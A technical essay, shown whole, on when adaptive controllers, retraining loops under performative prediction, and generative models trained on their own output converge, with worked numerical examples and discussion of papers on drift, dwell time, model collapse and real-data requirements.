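Each remedy stops the drift but leaves an error when there is a disturbance. Leakage leaves an error even without a disturbance, because the gain falls until the plant is on the edge of instability, and only a non-zero state keeps the gain from falling further. The dead zone and projection avoid this, but the designer has to choose their limits well. A cap on the gain must be high enough to stabilise every plant that might occur and low enough that the unmodelled lag does not destabilise the loop.

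If such a cap exists, projection solves part of the problem shown by the Rohrs counterexample. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that with projection all signals stay bounded from any initial state and for any bounded command, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the lag in the counterexample. Their proof follows the gain to its limit, where the loop behaves almost like one with a fixed, stabilising gain. The theorem does not show that the error goes to zero, and its plant equation has no disturbance, whereas three of the five simulations in the first table include one.

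### A perfect fit to the wrong plant

The rule dk/dt = gx² adjusts the gain directly. Many adaptive controllers instead estimate a model of the plant from recent data and apply the gain that would be right if the model were correct. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. It can fail badly even when the model fits the data perfectly.

Suppose the learner in the running example is given the plant's form, x' = ax + bu, but not the values a = 1.2 and b = 1. While the controller applies u = −0.7x, the data always show x' = 0.5x. Every pair (a, b) with a − 0.7b = 0.5 fits the data exactly, including a = 0.64 and b = 0.2. Under that model, a gain of 3.2 would bring the state to zero in one step. On the real plant, this gain multiplies the state by 1.2 − 3.2 = −2 at each step.

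More data from the old controller would not have revealed the mistake, however long it ran. The first step under the new gain does reveal it, because only a = 1.2 and b = 1 fit both the old and new data, but the plant has to survive that step. Anderson concludes from such cases that a model identified from data is valid only for a limited range of controllers, so switching to a controller that the model recommends may cause instability.

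A controller can use a false model without ever producing data that contradict it. Suppose the controller is designed to minimise the sum of x² + u² over time. The best gain for the real plant is 0.79. For a model with a = 0.893 and b = 0.5, the best gain is 0.614, and under that gain both the model and the real plant multiply the state by 0.586. The data therefore always fit the false model, so the controller keeps using the wrong gain, and the sum is about 7 per cent larger than it would be with the best one.

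Annaswamy and Fradkov cite a 1985 proof that estimates can converge to false values in this way with positive probability. Campi and Kumar later proposed favouring models that predict better control performance. In the example, this moves the estimate away from the false model, because other models fit the data equally well and predict better performance. If one of those is also false, using it for control produces data that contradict it.

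The correlation between inputs and sensor noise adds a further error. Suppose the controller reads x + v, where v is fresh noise at each step, and nothing else disturbs the loop. Fitting each reading to the previous one by least squares then gives a multiplier of about −0.23 instead of 0.5.

### Persistent excitation and the cost of probing

Data can identify a plant only if they vary enough, a condition made precise by persistent excitation. Let φ be the vector of signals that the unknown parameters multiply, which in the running example is (x, u). Then φ is persistently exciting if, for some window length T and some α > 0, its squared components in every direction add up to at least α over every window of length T. When u = −0.7x, the component in the direction (0.7, 1) is proportional to 0.7x + u, which is always zero. The data therefore contain no information about changes to a and b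 in that direction.

One remedy is to add a probing signal r, so that u = −0.7x + r. If r is randomly 0.1 or −0.1 at each step, the real plant follows x' = 0.5x + r, while the false model with b = 0.2 predicts 0.5x + 0.2r. The prediction is off by 0.08 at every step, which the learner can easily detect. A constant r, such as 0.1, would not be enough, because x and u would settle at 0.2 and −0.04 and stop providing new information.

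The random signal used for probing keeps the state from settling, so it stays at a typical distance of 0.12 from the target. A controller has to probe the plant to learn about it, but must also be cautious enough to keep it stable. Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 as dual control, and machine-learning researchers call it exploration versus exploitation. One compromise is to let the probing fade as the estimates improve.

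Annaswamy and Fradkov emphasise that a controller often doesn't need to learn the true parameters. The proof for dk/dt = gx² shows that the state converges without probing if there is no disturbance. Excitation matters much more when there is a disturbance. For a standard adaptive controller with a bounded disturbance, they report that enough excitation relative to the size of the disturbance keeps every signal bounded, even without a dead zone or the other changes to the update rule. With too little excitation, the gain can drift to infinity.

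### Bursting

An adaptive loop can also fail repeatedly, with long quiet periods in between. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain this behavior, called bursting, with a plant of the same form as the running example. While the state is close to its target, the data are uninformative and small disturbances make the estimates drift. In the running example, the drift does little visible harm until the gain approaches 2.2. Beyond that value, the state swings from one side of the target to the other, farther each time. These swings provide the missing excitation, so the estimates improve and the loop becomes quiet again, after which the drift resumes.

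*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) showed that a wide class of estimation algorithms can burst when excitation is insufficient, and derived a lower bound on how badly they perform in the worst case. Good performance over a long period is therefore weak evidence that an adaptive controller is safe. It may even be a warning sign, because the controller stops learning when its error stays near zero. Monitoring should cover the parameters as well as the error.

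### Learning quickly while the error is small

The proofs above allow a small error to grow to many times its starting size. With a = 1, g = 1 and k₀ = 0, a state that starts at 0.001 grows to about 1 before the gain is large enough to stop it, because the gain rises only in proportion to x². Starting closer to the target does not lower this peak.

Miller (2017), in *Classical Pole Placement Adaptive Control Revisited*, traces a similar problem in discrete time to a common precaution. The original estimation rule changes the parameters by the smallest amount that explains the latest measurement. It divides by |φ|², which could be close to zero, so designers usually add a constant to |φ|² before dividing. The estimator then learns very slowly when the signals are small.

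In the running example, suppose the controller starts with the false model a = 0.64, b = 0.2 and always applies the gain that would bring the modelled state to zero. With the original rule, one step from x = 0.001 to −0.002 lowers the gain from 3.2 to 0.60, which stabilises the plant. If the constant is 1, the gain barely changes at first, and the state grows to about 180 times its starting size before it begins to shrink.

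Miller returned to the original rule and added projection onto a known set of possible plants. He proved that, even without persistent excitation, the loop then converges exponentially and the effect of noise is at most a fixed multiple of its size. The loop also tolerates some unmodelled dynamics and gradual changes in the plant. The set must be bounded and convex, and must not contain any plant with internal behaviour that the input cannot influence. In the running example, this rules out b = 0, so a designer who knows only that b is between −1 and 1 could not use the theorem.

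### Neural models from closed-loop data

The designer can also use the controller that collected the data to restrict the model. Meroi and colleagues do this for neural networks by building a copy of the controller into the model. The copy subtracts the controller's contribution from the input, and a trainable network S, which is stable by construction, maps what remains to the output. In the running example, what remains is u + 0.7x, and the correct S is the stable system x' = 0.5x + (u + 0.7x), even though the plant is unstable. If the sensor has no noise, u + 0.7x is the probing signal r, so the learner can fit S to the response to r as if there were no feedback. Because the designer chooses r independently of the noise, this also avoids the bias described above, at least for linear systems.

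Meroi and colleagues prove that every stable S gives a model that the original controller stabilises, and that every plant the controller stabilises corresponds to exactly one S. The first result requires the controller to be stable and to amplify differences between its inputs by at most a fixed factor. In their experiments, the method identified unstable plants for which models without the guarantee diverged. When excitation was weak, it also did better than methods that ignore the controller.

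The guarantee does not identify the right plant. The false model with a = 0.64 and b = 0.2 corresponds to x' = 0.5x + 0.2(u + 0.7x), which is also stable, so only varying r can rule it out. The guarantee applies only to the controller that collected the data, not to the gain of 3.2 calculated from the false model.

### When updates come in steps

Most deployed learning systems run one version for a while and then replace it, rather than adjusting their parameters continuously. Each version may have its own Lyapunov function, and the function's value, V, can jump when one function replaces another, even though the plant's state hasn't changed.

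Dwell time is the interval between updates. Suppose an update can raise V fourfold and V then falls by 10 per cent per step. After n steps, V is at most 4 × 0.9ⁿ times its value before the update. This factor is 1.02 for n = 13 and 0.92 for n = 14, so the proof requires updates to be at least 14 steps apart. A requirement on the average dwell time instead allows a few updates in quick succession if longer gaps make up for them, but three updates at once could raise V 64-fold before it starts to fall.

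The required interval between switches depends on the choice of V as well as on the loop. The earlier rules (x, y) → (2y, 0) and (x, y) → (0, 2x) made the state quadruple every two steps when they alternated. For the first rule, V = x² + 5y² falls by at least 20 per cent per step, and 5x² + y² does the same for the second. Switching between them can multiply V by up to 5, so the proof requires 8 steps between switches. With 100 in place of 5, a switch can multiply V by up to 100, but V falls by at least 96 per cent per step, so 2 steps are enough. No waiting is necessary if one function works for every version, as x² does in the running example for any fixed range of gains strictly between 0.2 and 2.2.

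A dwell-time proof assumes that each new version of the controller stabilises the plant. If an update sets the gain to a destabilising value such as 3.2, waiting longer afterwards only gives the state more time to grow. The proof also assumes that updates do not change the plant's dynamics, which may be false when the plant is a population of people.

### Agents that adapt and switch at once

Eslami and Yu combine dwell time with continuous adaptation. In their theorem, an agent adjusts parameters θ while also switching between several controllers, each with its own Lyapunov function V. They make three assumptions:

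- θ always stays in a bounded set, and if it were frozen at any value in that set, each controller would make V fall at a rate of at least γV.
- The movement of θ raises V at a rate of at most LρV, where ρ is the maximum speed of θ and L measures how sensitive V is to it.
- A switch multiplies V by at most ν.

Between switches, V then falls at a rate of at least (γ − Lρ)V. If γ − Lρ is positive and the average time between switches exceeds ln ν/(γ − Lρ), V falls more between switches than it jumps at them, and the plant's state converges exponentially to the target. The parameters are only guaranteed to stay bounded, as in the older adaptive proofs.

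The first assumption is the most demanding because it rules out the agent ever choosing a destabilising parameter. Drift and false models have led adaptive controllers to choose such parameters. A designer can enforce the assumption by projection, but only if they know the plant well enough to tell which parameters are safe.

The switching condition is easier to enforce. Eslami and Yu suggest hysteresis, in which the agent switches one way when a score rises above h and switches back only when it falls below −h. If the score changes by at most M per second, switches are at least 2h/M seconds apart. With h = 0.1 and M = 0.05, that is 4 seconds, which exceeds the 3.5-second minimum in the earlier example. When a language model makes the decisions, Eslami and Yu recommend treating its outputs as proposals and having a conventional program reject any that come too soon or would change the parameters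 too fast.

A second theorem adds delays, changing goals and changes to the agent's software tools, but its printed conditions conflict. They require V to be positive whenever θ is not zero, and to decay to zero while θ is frozen. Both conditions can hold only if θ is always zero, which rules out adaptation. Measuring V against the plant and memory alone would remove the conflict, and the proof would show that those two converge.

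Neither simulation includes adapting parameters, so they do not test either theorem's bound. The first is the switching example described earlier, whose reported instability cannot occur with the printed matrices. In the second, the agent alternates between direct feedback and a longer pipeline that estimates the state. The state grew much more when each pipeline ran for eight steps at a time than when they alternated at every step. Slower switching should eventually help if each pipeline stabilises the plant on its own, so this result suggests that the longer one does not.

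## Does retraining settle when the world responds to the deployed model?

Economists have long known that a plant made up of people can change when its controller does. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that relationships fitted to past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new economic policy. For example, the data might show low unemployment whenever inflation is high. If a government raises inflation to create jobs, firms and workers come to expect the higher inflation and set prices and wages accordingly, so the relationship breaks down. This argument is known as the Lucas critique, although Ragnar Frisch had made it in 1938.

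A published forecast can change the outcome it describes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who concluded in 1928 that it made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose a pollster publishes a candidate's expected share of the vote, and the actual share depends continuously on the published one. If we plot the actual share against the published share, the curve runs from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast is correct. A correct forecast therefore exists, but a pollster who keeps revising the forecast after each result may never reach it.

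### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, study the same problem for machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. For a lender, it describes who applies and who repays when that model sets the interest rates. They assume the map itself does not change, so deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution.

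Each round of retraining deploys θ, collects data from D(θ) and finds the parameters G(θ) with the lowest average loss on those data. A model is performatively stable if G(θ) = θ, so retraining returns the same model. In the terms of the earlier sections, the parameters are the state, G is the update rule and a performatively stable model is an equilibrium. This equilibrium need not be stable in Lyapunov's sense, because the definition does not require retraining to return to it after a disturbance. It also may not be the model with the lowest loss after deployment. A later section covers the separate problem of finding that model.

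### When retraining is a contraction

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how much the data respond. If two models differ by r, their data distributions differ by at most εr. The distance between distributions is the smallest average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
- The curvature γ limits how flat the loss can be. On any fixed distribution, the average gradient at distance r from the best model has size at least γr.
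- The smoothness L limits how much the data affect the gradient. Moving a data point by a distance r changes its gradient by at most Lr.

The theorem states that retraining converges to a unique performatively stable model if ε < γ/L.

To prove this, take two models θ and φ. The retrained model G(φ) is the best one on D(φ), so the average gradient there is zero. Now evaluate the gradient at the same parameters but on D(θ). The two distributions are at most ε|θ − φ| apart, so this gradient has size at most Lε|θ − φ|. But the best model on D(θ) is G(θ), so the gradient at G(φ) must also be at least γ|G(θ) − G(φ)|. Together these give

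|G(θ) − G(φ)| ≤ (εL/γ)·|θ − φ|.

If εL/γ is below 1, G is a contraction, so retraining converges to a unique fixed point, and the distance to that point is a Lyapunov function for the retraining loop. (If the best model lies on the edge of the permitted set, the gradient there may not be zero, but a similar argument gives the same bound.)

With εL/γ = 0.8, the distance falls below one per cent of its starting value after 21 rounds. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method that retrains only on the latest data can guarantee faster convergence.

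The theorem also assumes unlimited data in each round. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues require ε to be below half the previous limit, and the models then reach only a small neighbourhood of the stable model. The number of samples in their bound grows exponentially with the number of variables in each data point.

### What happens when the condition fails

Perdomo and colleagues show that the limit on ε cannot be relaxed in general. In their example, a model predicts a single number θ with squared error as the loss, and the outcome is always 1 + εθ. The best prediction after each round is the outcome itself, so retraining gives θ' = 1 + εθ. L and γ are equal in this example, so the theorem requires ε < 1. At ε = 1, the prediction rises by 1 every round and there is no stable model. When ε > 1, the prediction moves away from the stable model at an increasing rate unless it starts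 there.

A sudden change in behaviour can prevent convergence even if the prediction stays within fixed limits. Suppose people do the opposite of what the model predicts, so the outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. No finite sensitivity bound ε holds for this map, because an arbitrarily small change in θ near 1/2 can change the outcome by 1.

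Whether retraining settles also depends on the loss. If the loss is linear in θ, it has no curvature, so the best model always lies at one end of the permitted range. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the model jumps between the two ends in every round, however small ε is.

In practice, though, retraining often converges even when the theorem does not guarantee it. Perdomo and colleagues used about 18,000 real credit records to simulate a lender whose applicants could change three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Given the curvature and smoothness they report, the theorem guarantees convergence only when the sensitivity ε is below about 0.027, and 0.01 was the only value they tried that met this condition. They also tested a version that takes a single gradient step per round, which converged at low sensitivities even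 though none of them met the corresponding theorem's condition. Both methods diverged at high sensitivities.

Khorsandi and colleagues suggest training on older data too. In a related framework with a different measure of sensitivity, an equal mixture of the last two rounds' data guarantees convergence when the quantity corresponding to εL/γ is below 1.155 rather than 1. Whether this helps depends on the direction of the feedback. Suppose the outcome is 1 + bθ with b = −1.5, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts heavy traffic there. Retraining on only the latest data gives 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75 and keeps swinging wider. The mixture gives 0, 1, 0.25, 0.06, 0.77, 0.38 and settles at 0.4. If b is above 1, older data only slow the growth.

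### Strong influence and the stable signal

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers models whose influence is too strong for the contraction theorem to apply. One of his examples is a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently. Hardt assumes that a video with prediction f has an average watch time of s + bf. The stable signal s is the part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the effect of the video's quality, and b is the strength of the model's influence.

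The platform retrains by minimising the squared error plus a penalty of p·f². Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + p)f' = s + bf, so

f' = (s + bf)/(1 + p).

With s = 1 and a first prediction of 0, the values are:

| Influence b | Penalty p | Predictions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0, 1, 1.8, 2.44 | approach 5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 | grow without limit |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.88, 1.16 | approach 2 |

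Each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by b/(1 + p), so retraining converges when b lies between −(1 + p) and 1 + p. Engineers normally use such a penalty to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it weakens the feedback. In the contraction theorem's terms, the penalty raises the curvature from 2 to 2(1 + p) while the smoothness L stays at 2, so the permitted sensitivity rises from 1 to 1 + p.

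The second row of the table also has an equilibrium, at −2, since 1 + 1.5 × (−2) = −2. It is performatively stable by definition, but retraining from −1.9 gives −1.85 and then −1.78, further from −2 each time. A negative watch time is impossible, so the platform would have no use for this model even if it could find it.

The penalised model has a different fault, which is that its predictions are too low. When it predicts 2, the average watch time is 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4. The actual outcome is (1 + p) times the prediction, and retraining never corrects this because the penalty outweighs the error. Hardt's main result is that the predictions still rank the videos correctly. If b is the same for every video, each prediction approaches s/(1 + p − b), which is the stable signal multiplied by a constant.

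This holds even if the first model ranks the videos in the wrong order. Suppose video A has a signal of 1 and video B a signal of 3, but the first model predicts 10 for A and 0 for B. With b = 1.5 and p = 1, retraining lowers A's prediction to 8, 6.5, 5.4, 4.5 and 3.9, and raises B's to 1.5, 2.6, 3.5, 4.1 and 4.6. B moves ahead at the fifth retraining, and the predictions then approach 2 for A and 6 for B.

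To choose p, the platform needs an upper limit on b, which it may be able to estimate from successive versions of the model. If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the ranking then converges to that of the stable signal for any positive b, unless the first model is exactly the reverse of the signal. With nine parts of influence to one part of signal, the error (the tangent of half the angle between model and signal) shrinks by at least 10 per cent per round, so it falls tenfold within 22 rounds.

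### What the affine model assumes

The ranking result depends on the influence b being the same for every item. Suppose video A has a signal of 1 and an influence of 1.5, while video B has a signal of 2 and an influence of 0.5. With p = 1, the predictions approach 2 for A and 1.33 for B, so the worse video permanently ranks higher. Hardt proves that predictions still converge when influence varies between items, but notes that the limit may no longer point in the direction of the stable signal.

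The response must also be affine, meaning a fixed part plus a part proportional to the prediction. Real responses usually have limits. If no video is longer than 10 minutes, unpenalised retraining with b = 1.5 stops at 10 instead of growing for ever, but it reaches 10 for every video with a positive signal, so those videos can no longer be ranked. Hardt extends the theory to some curved responses. For example, the log-odds of a click can be affine in the model's score, so that the click probability levels off near 0 and 1. But the training loss must match the shape of the response, so the platform must know that shape.

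Hardt also assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit the average outcome for each item, and some data on every kind of item in every round. The last assumption fails for a lender that observes repayment only from applicants it accepts. The lender's model then both changes how people behave and determines whose outcomes the lender sees. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on the observed outcomes can undermine the guarantee of convergence.

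The signal s may change over time. If s alternates between 1 and 3 with the seasons, while b stays at 0.5 with no penalty, the predictions eventually alternate between 3.33 and 4.67 instead of settling at a single equilibrium. Hardt proves that any two starting models converge to the same trajectory as long as the influence stays at or below a fixed limit that is less than 1 + p.

### Populations with memory

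A distribution map depends only on the current model, but people may also remember earlier ones. A listener's taste in music can reflect years of recommendations. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, describe a model of such populations by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj. In each round, a share of the distribution comes from D(θ) for the current model θ, and the rest carries over from the previous round. The augmented state therefore includes the population's distribution as well as the model. Khorsandi and colleagues report that Brown's group proved convergence to an equilibrium pair of a distribution and a model, under a sensitivity condition that also covers the population's dependence on its own past.

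Hardt's example shows how memory affects convergence. Without a penalty, the new prediction f equals the last average outcome. The next average outcome is (1 − a)f + a(1 + bf), so each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 1 − a(1 − b).

| Influence b | Multiplier without memory (a = 1) | Multiplier with a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.375 |

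The population's memory slows a self-reinforcing loop but doesn't change whether it converges. This memory can stabilise a self-defeating loop, because the population no longer reacts fully to each new model before the next one arrives.

Slow reactions also make an unstable loop hard to recognise. Suppose a is 0.01 and the platform retrains every month, starting from a prediction of 0. After a year the prediction is 0.119 if b is 0.8 and 0.123 if b is 1.5. A small amount of noise would hide that difference, even though the first loop will eventually settle at 5 and the second will grow without limit.

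### Stability for a mixture of models

Even if a performatively stable model exists, it may be hard to find. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that the problem is PPAD-complete when εL/γ is above 1, which puts it in the same class as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. Such problems have no known efficient method. Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by looking for a stable mixture of models instead of a single one.

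In online learning, an algorithm chooses a model in each round before it receives that round's data. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round has an upper bound that approaches zero as the rounds continue, even if an opponent picks the data after seeing each model. Gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps has this property when the loss is convex and both the gradients and the set of permitted models are bounded. Retraining on all past data also has it if the loss has positive curvature as well.

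Farina and Perdomo prove that any no-regret algorithm yields a performatively stable mixture. After T rounds, the mixture picks one of the T models at random for each new decision. On the data that the mixture induces, no single model beats the mixture's expected loss by more than the regret divided by T. The theorem requires a bounded loss but no assumption about how people respond.

The proof starts from the fact that the mixture uses each of the T models equally often. The data it induces are therefore an average of D(θ₁), ..., D(θ_T), and the algorithm has already received a sample from each. The regret bound limits how much better any fixed model could have done on those samples. The samples differ from their distributions by chance, but these differences average out to zero because the algorithm fixed each model before its sample arrived.

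In the example where people do the opposite of the prediction, no single model is stable, but a mixture of models is. Retraining on all past data produces the models 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. Half of these models are at 1/2, where the outcome is 0, and nearly all the others are just below it, where the outcome is 1. The mixture therefore produces equal numbers of zeros and ones, so the best fixed prediction is 1/2. The theorem bounds the expected advantage of any fixed model over the mixture by 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000.

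Farina and Perdomo argue that their result helps explain why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback, but that depends on what counts as runaway. In Hardt's example with b = 1.5 and no penalty, the loss is bounded if predictions are restricted to between 0 and 10. Retraining on all past data from a start of 0 then raises the prediction to 10 in about 28 rounds, and it stays there. The model is performatively stable because the outcome is now 16 and 10 is the best permitted prediction, but the feedback did run away until the limit on predictions stopped it. In Lyapunov's terms, the theorem does not show that the parameters converge or that the loop recovers from a disturbance.

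The theorem extends to populations with memory, again without assumptions about how they respond, but the guarantee then covers only the sequence of models the algorithm deployed. A company that later picks at random from the same models may get different data, because the population has changed since.

Farina and Perdomo's result also extends to several companies whose models affect the same people. An earlier theorem required the square root of the sum of the squares of the companies' contraction factors to be below 1, which rules out even four companies with a factor of 0.5 each. Farina and Perdomo only require each company to use a no-regret algorithm. The stable object is then a mixture over rounds, in which every company uses its model from the same randomly drawn round.

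### When the policy changes the plant

The same problem can arise in control when the plant responds to the controller's gain. In the running example, suppose the plant's growth factor depends on the gain, perhaps because the plant includes people who resist stronger control. At a gain of 0.7 the factor is 1.2, and raising the gain by 0.1 raises the factor by 0.1q. After each deployment, an engineer measures the growth factor and sets the new gain 0.5 below it, so that the state should halve at each step.

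Each retuning multiplies the gap between the gain and 0.7 by q. With q = 0.5, a gain of 1.1 falls to 0.9, then 0.8, and approaches 0.7. With q = 1.5, a gain of 0.8 rises to 0.85, then 0.93, and reaches 1.84 after six retunings. The growth factor is then 2.91, so the loop multiplies the state by 1.07 at each step and diverges. Each version had a valid certificate, V = x², for the plant the engineer had measured just before deploying that version.

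Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, study this kind of feedback over a run of T steps. Their plant is

x(t+1) = (A + Δ(t))x(t) + Bu(t) + w(t),

where w is noise and Δ(t) is a random change in the dynamics whose distribution depends on the policy. The controller applies u = −Kx plus a weighted sum of recent disturbances. K is fixed, so the policy consists of the weights, M. A policy is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected cost under the dynamics that it induces.

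The sensitivity can differ from step to step. Let ε(t) limit how much the distribution of Δ(t) responds to a change in M. Retuning converges to a unique stable policy if

Σ ε(t)·[ν(t+1) + … + ν(T)] < μ,

where the sum runs over t from 0 to T − 1. The weight ν(i) limits how much a change in the dynamics can affect the gradient of the cost at step i, and it grows with the possible size of the state. The number μ is a lower bound on the curvature of the total cost. This condition has the same form as ε < γ/L, except that a change in the dynamics at one step affects the cost at every later step, so early sensitivities count more often.

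The effect of timing depends on whether the loop is stable with K in place. If it is, the effects of early changes die out, and the condition holds if the sum of the sensitivities is below a threshold. If the state grows by a factor of at least ζ > 1 at each step, the condition can hold only if each sensitivity ε(t) is below a constant divided by ζ^(T−t) − 1. With ζ = 1.2 and T = 60, this limit is about 280,000 times stricter at the first step than at the last.

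Cai and colleagues tested this with a simulated investor who trades 10 stocks over 60 days. The policy is how the investor divides the money among the stocks, and the cost measures the risk. They used the same 60 sensitivities, ranging from about 0.0000001 to 0.14, in three different orders.

| Dynamics | Sensitivities rising over time | Falling over time | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | converges | converges | converges |
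| Unstable | converges | diverges | diverges |
| Mixed | converges | converges | converges |

The pattern matches the theory, but the settings printed in the paper could not have produced it. As printed, each stock's volatility comes from a normal distribution centred on log ε(t), clipped to between −0.6 and 0.6. If this is the natural logarithm, it is never above about −2, so nearly every volatility becomes −0.6 whatever the order. All the stocks then grow at the same rate, and the investor's choices have no effect on the dynamics. Cai and colleagues may have meant a log-normal distribution, which would give volatilities close to ε(t). Even then, the simulated stock prices don't react to the investor, and the dynamics depend on the policy only because different portfolios grow at different rates.

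Cai and colleagues explain the divergence by saying that large early sensitivities rule out a stable policy. Their theorem doesn't show this, because its condition is sufficient but not necessary. Their assumptions imply that a stable policy always exists. The best response to each policy is unique and changes continuously with it, and the set of permitted policies is convex, closed and bounded. Brouwer's theorem, the general form of Simon's argument about the square, therefore gives a fixed point. Large early sensitivities can remove the guarantee that there is only one such policy and that retuning will reach it.

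## Do generative models trained on their own output reach a steady state?

A generative model produces new data, such as text or images, that resemble its training data. When people publish its output and developers collect it as part of the next model's training data, they create a feedback loop even without a population that reacts to predictions. This loop can reach a steady state, but without real data, that state may be a model that produces the same thing every time.

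### Refitting a normal distribution

A normal distribution is one of the simplest generative models, with two parameters, a mean and a variance. Suppose we start with mean 0 and variance 1, draw 100 samples, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 samples from that one, and repeat. Each fit sets the new variance to the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the mean of the distribution they came from, so if the current variance is v, the next one is 0.99v on average.

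This is Kushner's supermartingale condition, with V = v and an expected drop of 0.01v per round. The expected variance falls to about 0.37 after 100 rounds and tends to zero, and the variance itself converges to zero with probability one. In most runs, the variance falls faster than the average does. The median after 100 rounds is about 0.13, lower than the average because a few runs with large variances pull the average up.

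The loop therefore converges, but to a model that always produces the same number. That number is random because the mean moves a little in each round. The mean's total squared drift is 1 on average, so the final number is typically as far from 0 as a single draw from the original distribution.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the bias in each round but doesn't prevent the collapse. The expected variance stays at 1 because a shrinking share of runs has growing variances, but in almost every run the variance goes to zero. With 100 samples in one dimension, the expected standard deviation falls by about 0.25 per cent per round. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) prove that the unbiased version collapses in any number of dimensions.

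Now suppose that 10 of the 100 samples in each round are new draws from the original distribution. If we ignore the drift in the mean, the next variance is on average

0.99(0.9v + 0.1) = 0.891v + 0.099,

which has its equilibrium at about 0.91. The distance from that equilibrium shrinks by about 11 per cent per round. (Including the drift raises the equilibrium to about 0.95, because real and synthetic samples then have different centres.) Even one real sample in 100 would hold the variance at about 0.5, again ignoring the drift. This update has the same form as the recursion of Hardt, with the real data as the stable signal, and Hardt extends that analysis to language models trained on such mixtures.

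### Model collapse

The worry about these loops comes from Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who described the degradation and named it model collapse. They published the work as a preprint in 2023 and then in *Nature* in 2024, as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They experimented with mixtures of normal distributions, variational autoencoders (a type of neural network), and language models. According to *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), every round of these experiments used the same number of samples, all from the previous model.

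According to *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), the main finding is that the tails of the original distribution, its rare cases, disappear. A word that makes up 1 per cent of a text has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 words. If it is absent and the next model only reproduces the sample's word frequencies, the word never comes back.

The rate of collapse depends on the number of samples. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus. For a normal distribution, the standard deviation reaches zero after roughly as many rounds as there are samples per round. With a million samples per round, sampling error alone would take about a million rounds to destroy the model's diversity. Neural networks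 also make systematic errors that larger samples do not remove, so they can degrade much sooner.

### How much real data is enough?

Bertrand and colleagues asked this for models in general. In their loop, a developer repeatedly fine-tunes a model on all the original real data plus λ synthetic samples for every real one. Let θ\* be the parameters that best fit an unlimited amount of real data. With unlimited samples, θ\* is an equilibrium, because adding data from the best-fitting model gives training no reason to move away from it. Their theorem states that retraining converges to θ\* if it starts close enough and

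λ(1 + Lδ/γ) < 1/2.

Here δ is the distance between the real distribution and the one θ\* produces, measured as in the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues. The number γ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss at θ\*, and L limits how much that curvature varies between data points. If the model can match the real distribution exactly, δ is 0 and λ must be below 1/2, so more than two-thirds of the training data must be real. If Lδ/γ is 0.5, the real share must be above three-quarters.

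The first model must be good enough to start near θ\*, but the theorem does not give a distance because it proves only that a region of attraction exists. The proof uses the derivative of the retraining map at θ\* to show that one round of retraining shrinks small errors. Further away, the loss of a neural network can have other local optima, and retraining might settle at one of those. Because the result is local, it requires assumptions about the loss only near θ\*, whereas the result of Perdomo and colleagues requires positive curvature everywhere.

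The limit on λ is sufficient but may be far stricter than necessary. For example, suppose we fit a normal distribution to unlimited samples, where the real data have variance 1 and the current model has variance v. The next model's variance is (1 + λv)/(1 + λ), which converges to 1 over repeated rounds for any λ. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, derive the looser condition λ < γ/(2Lδ), provided that Lδ is below γ. If Lδ/γ is 0.1, this lowers the required share of real data from 69 to 17 per cent.

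With finite samples, each retraining differs from its ideal result by some error, which acts like the disturbance d in x' = 0.5x + d. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the model stays in a neighbourhood of θ\* that shrinks with more data. Their bound widens slowly with the number of rounds, since a longer run is more likely to include an unusually bad sample.

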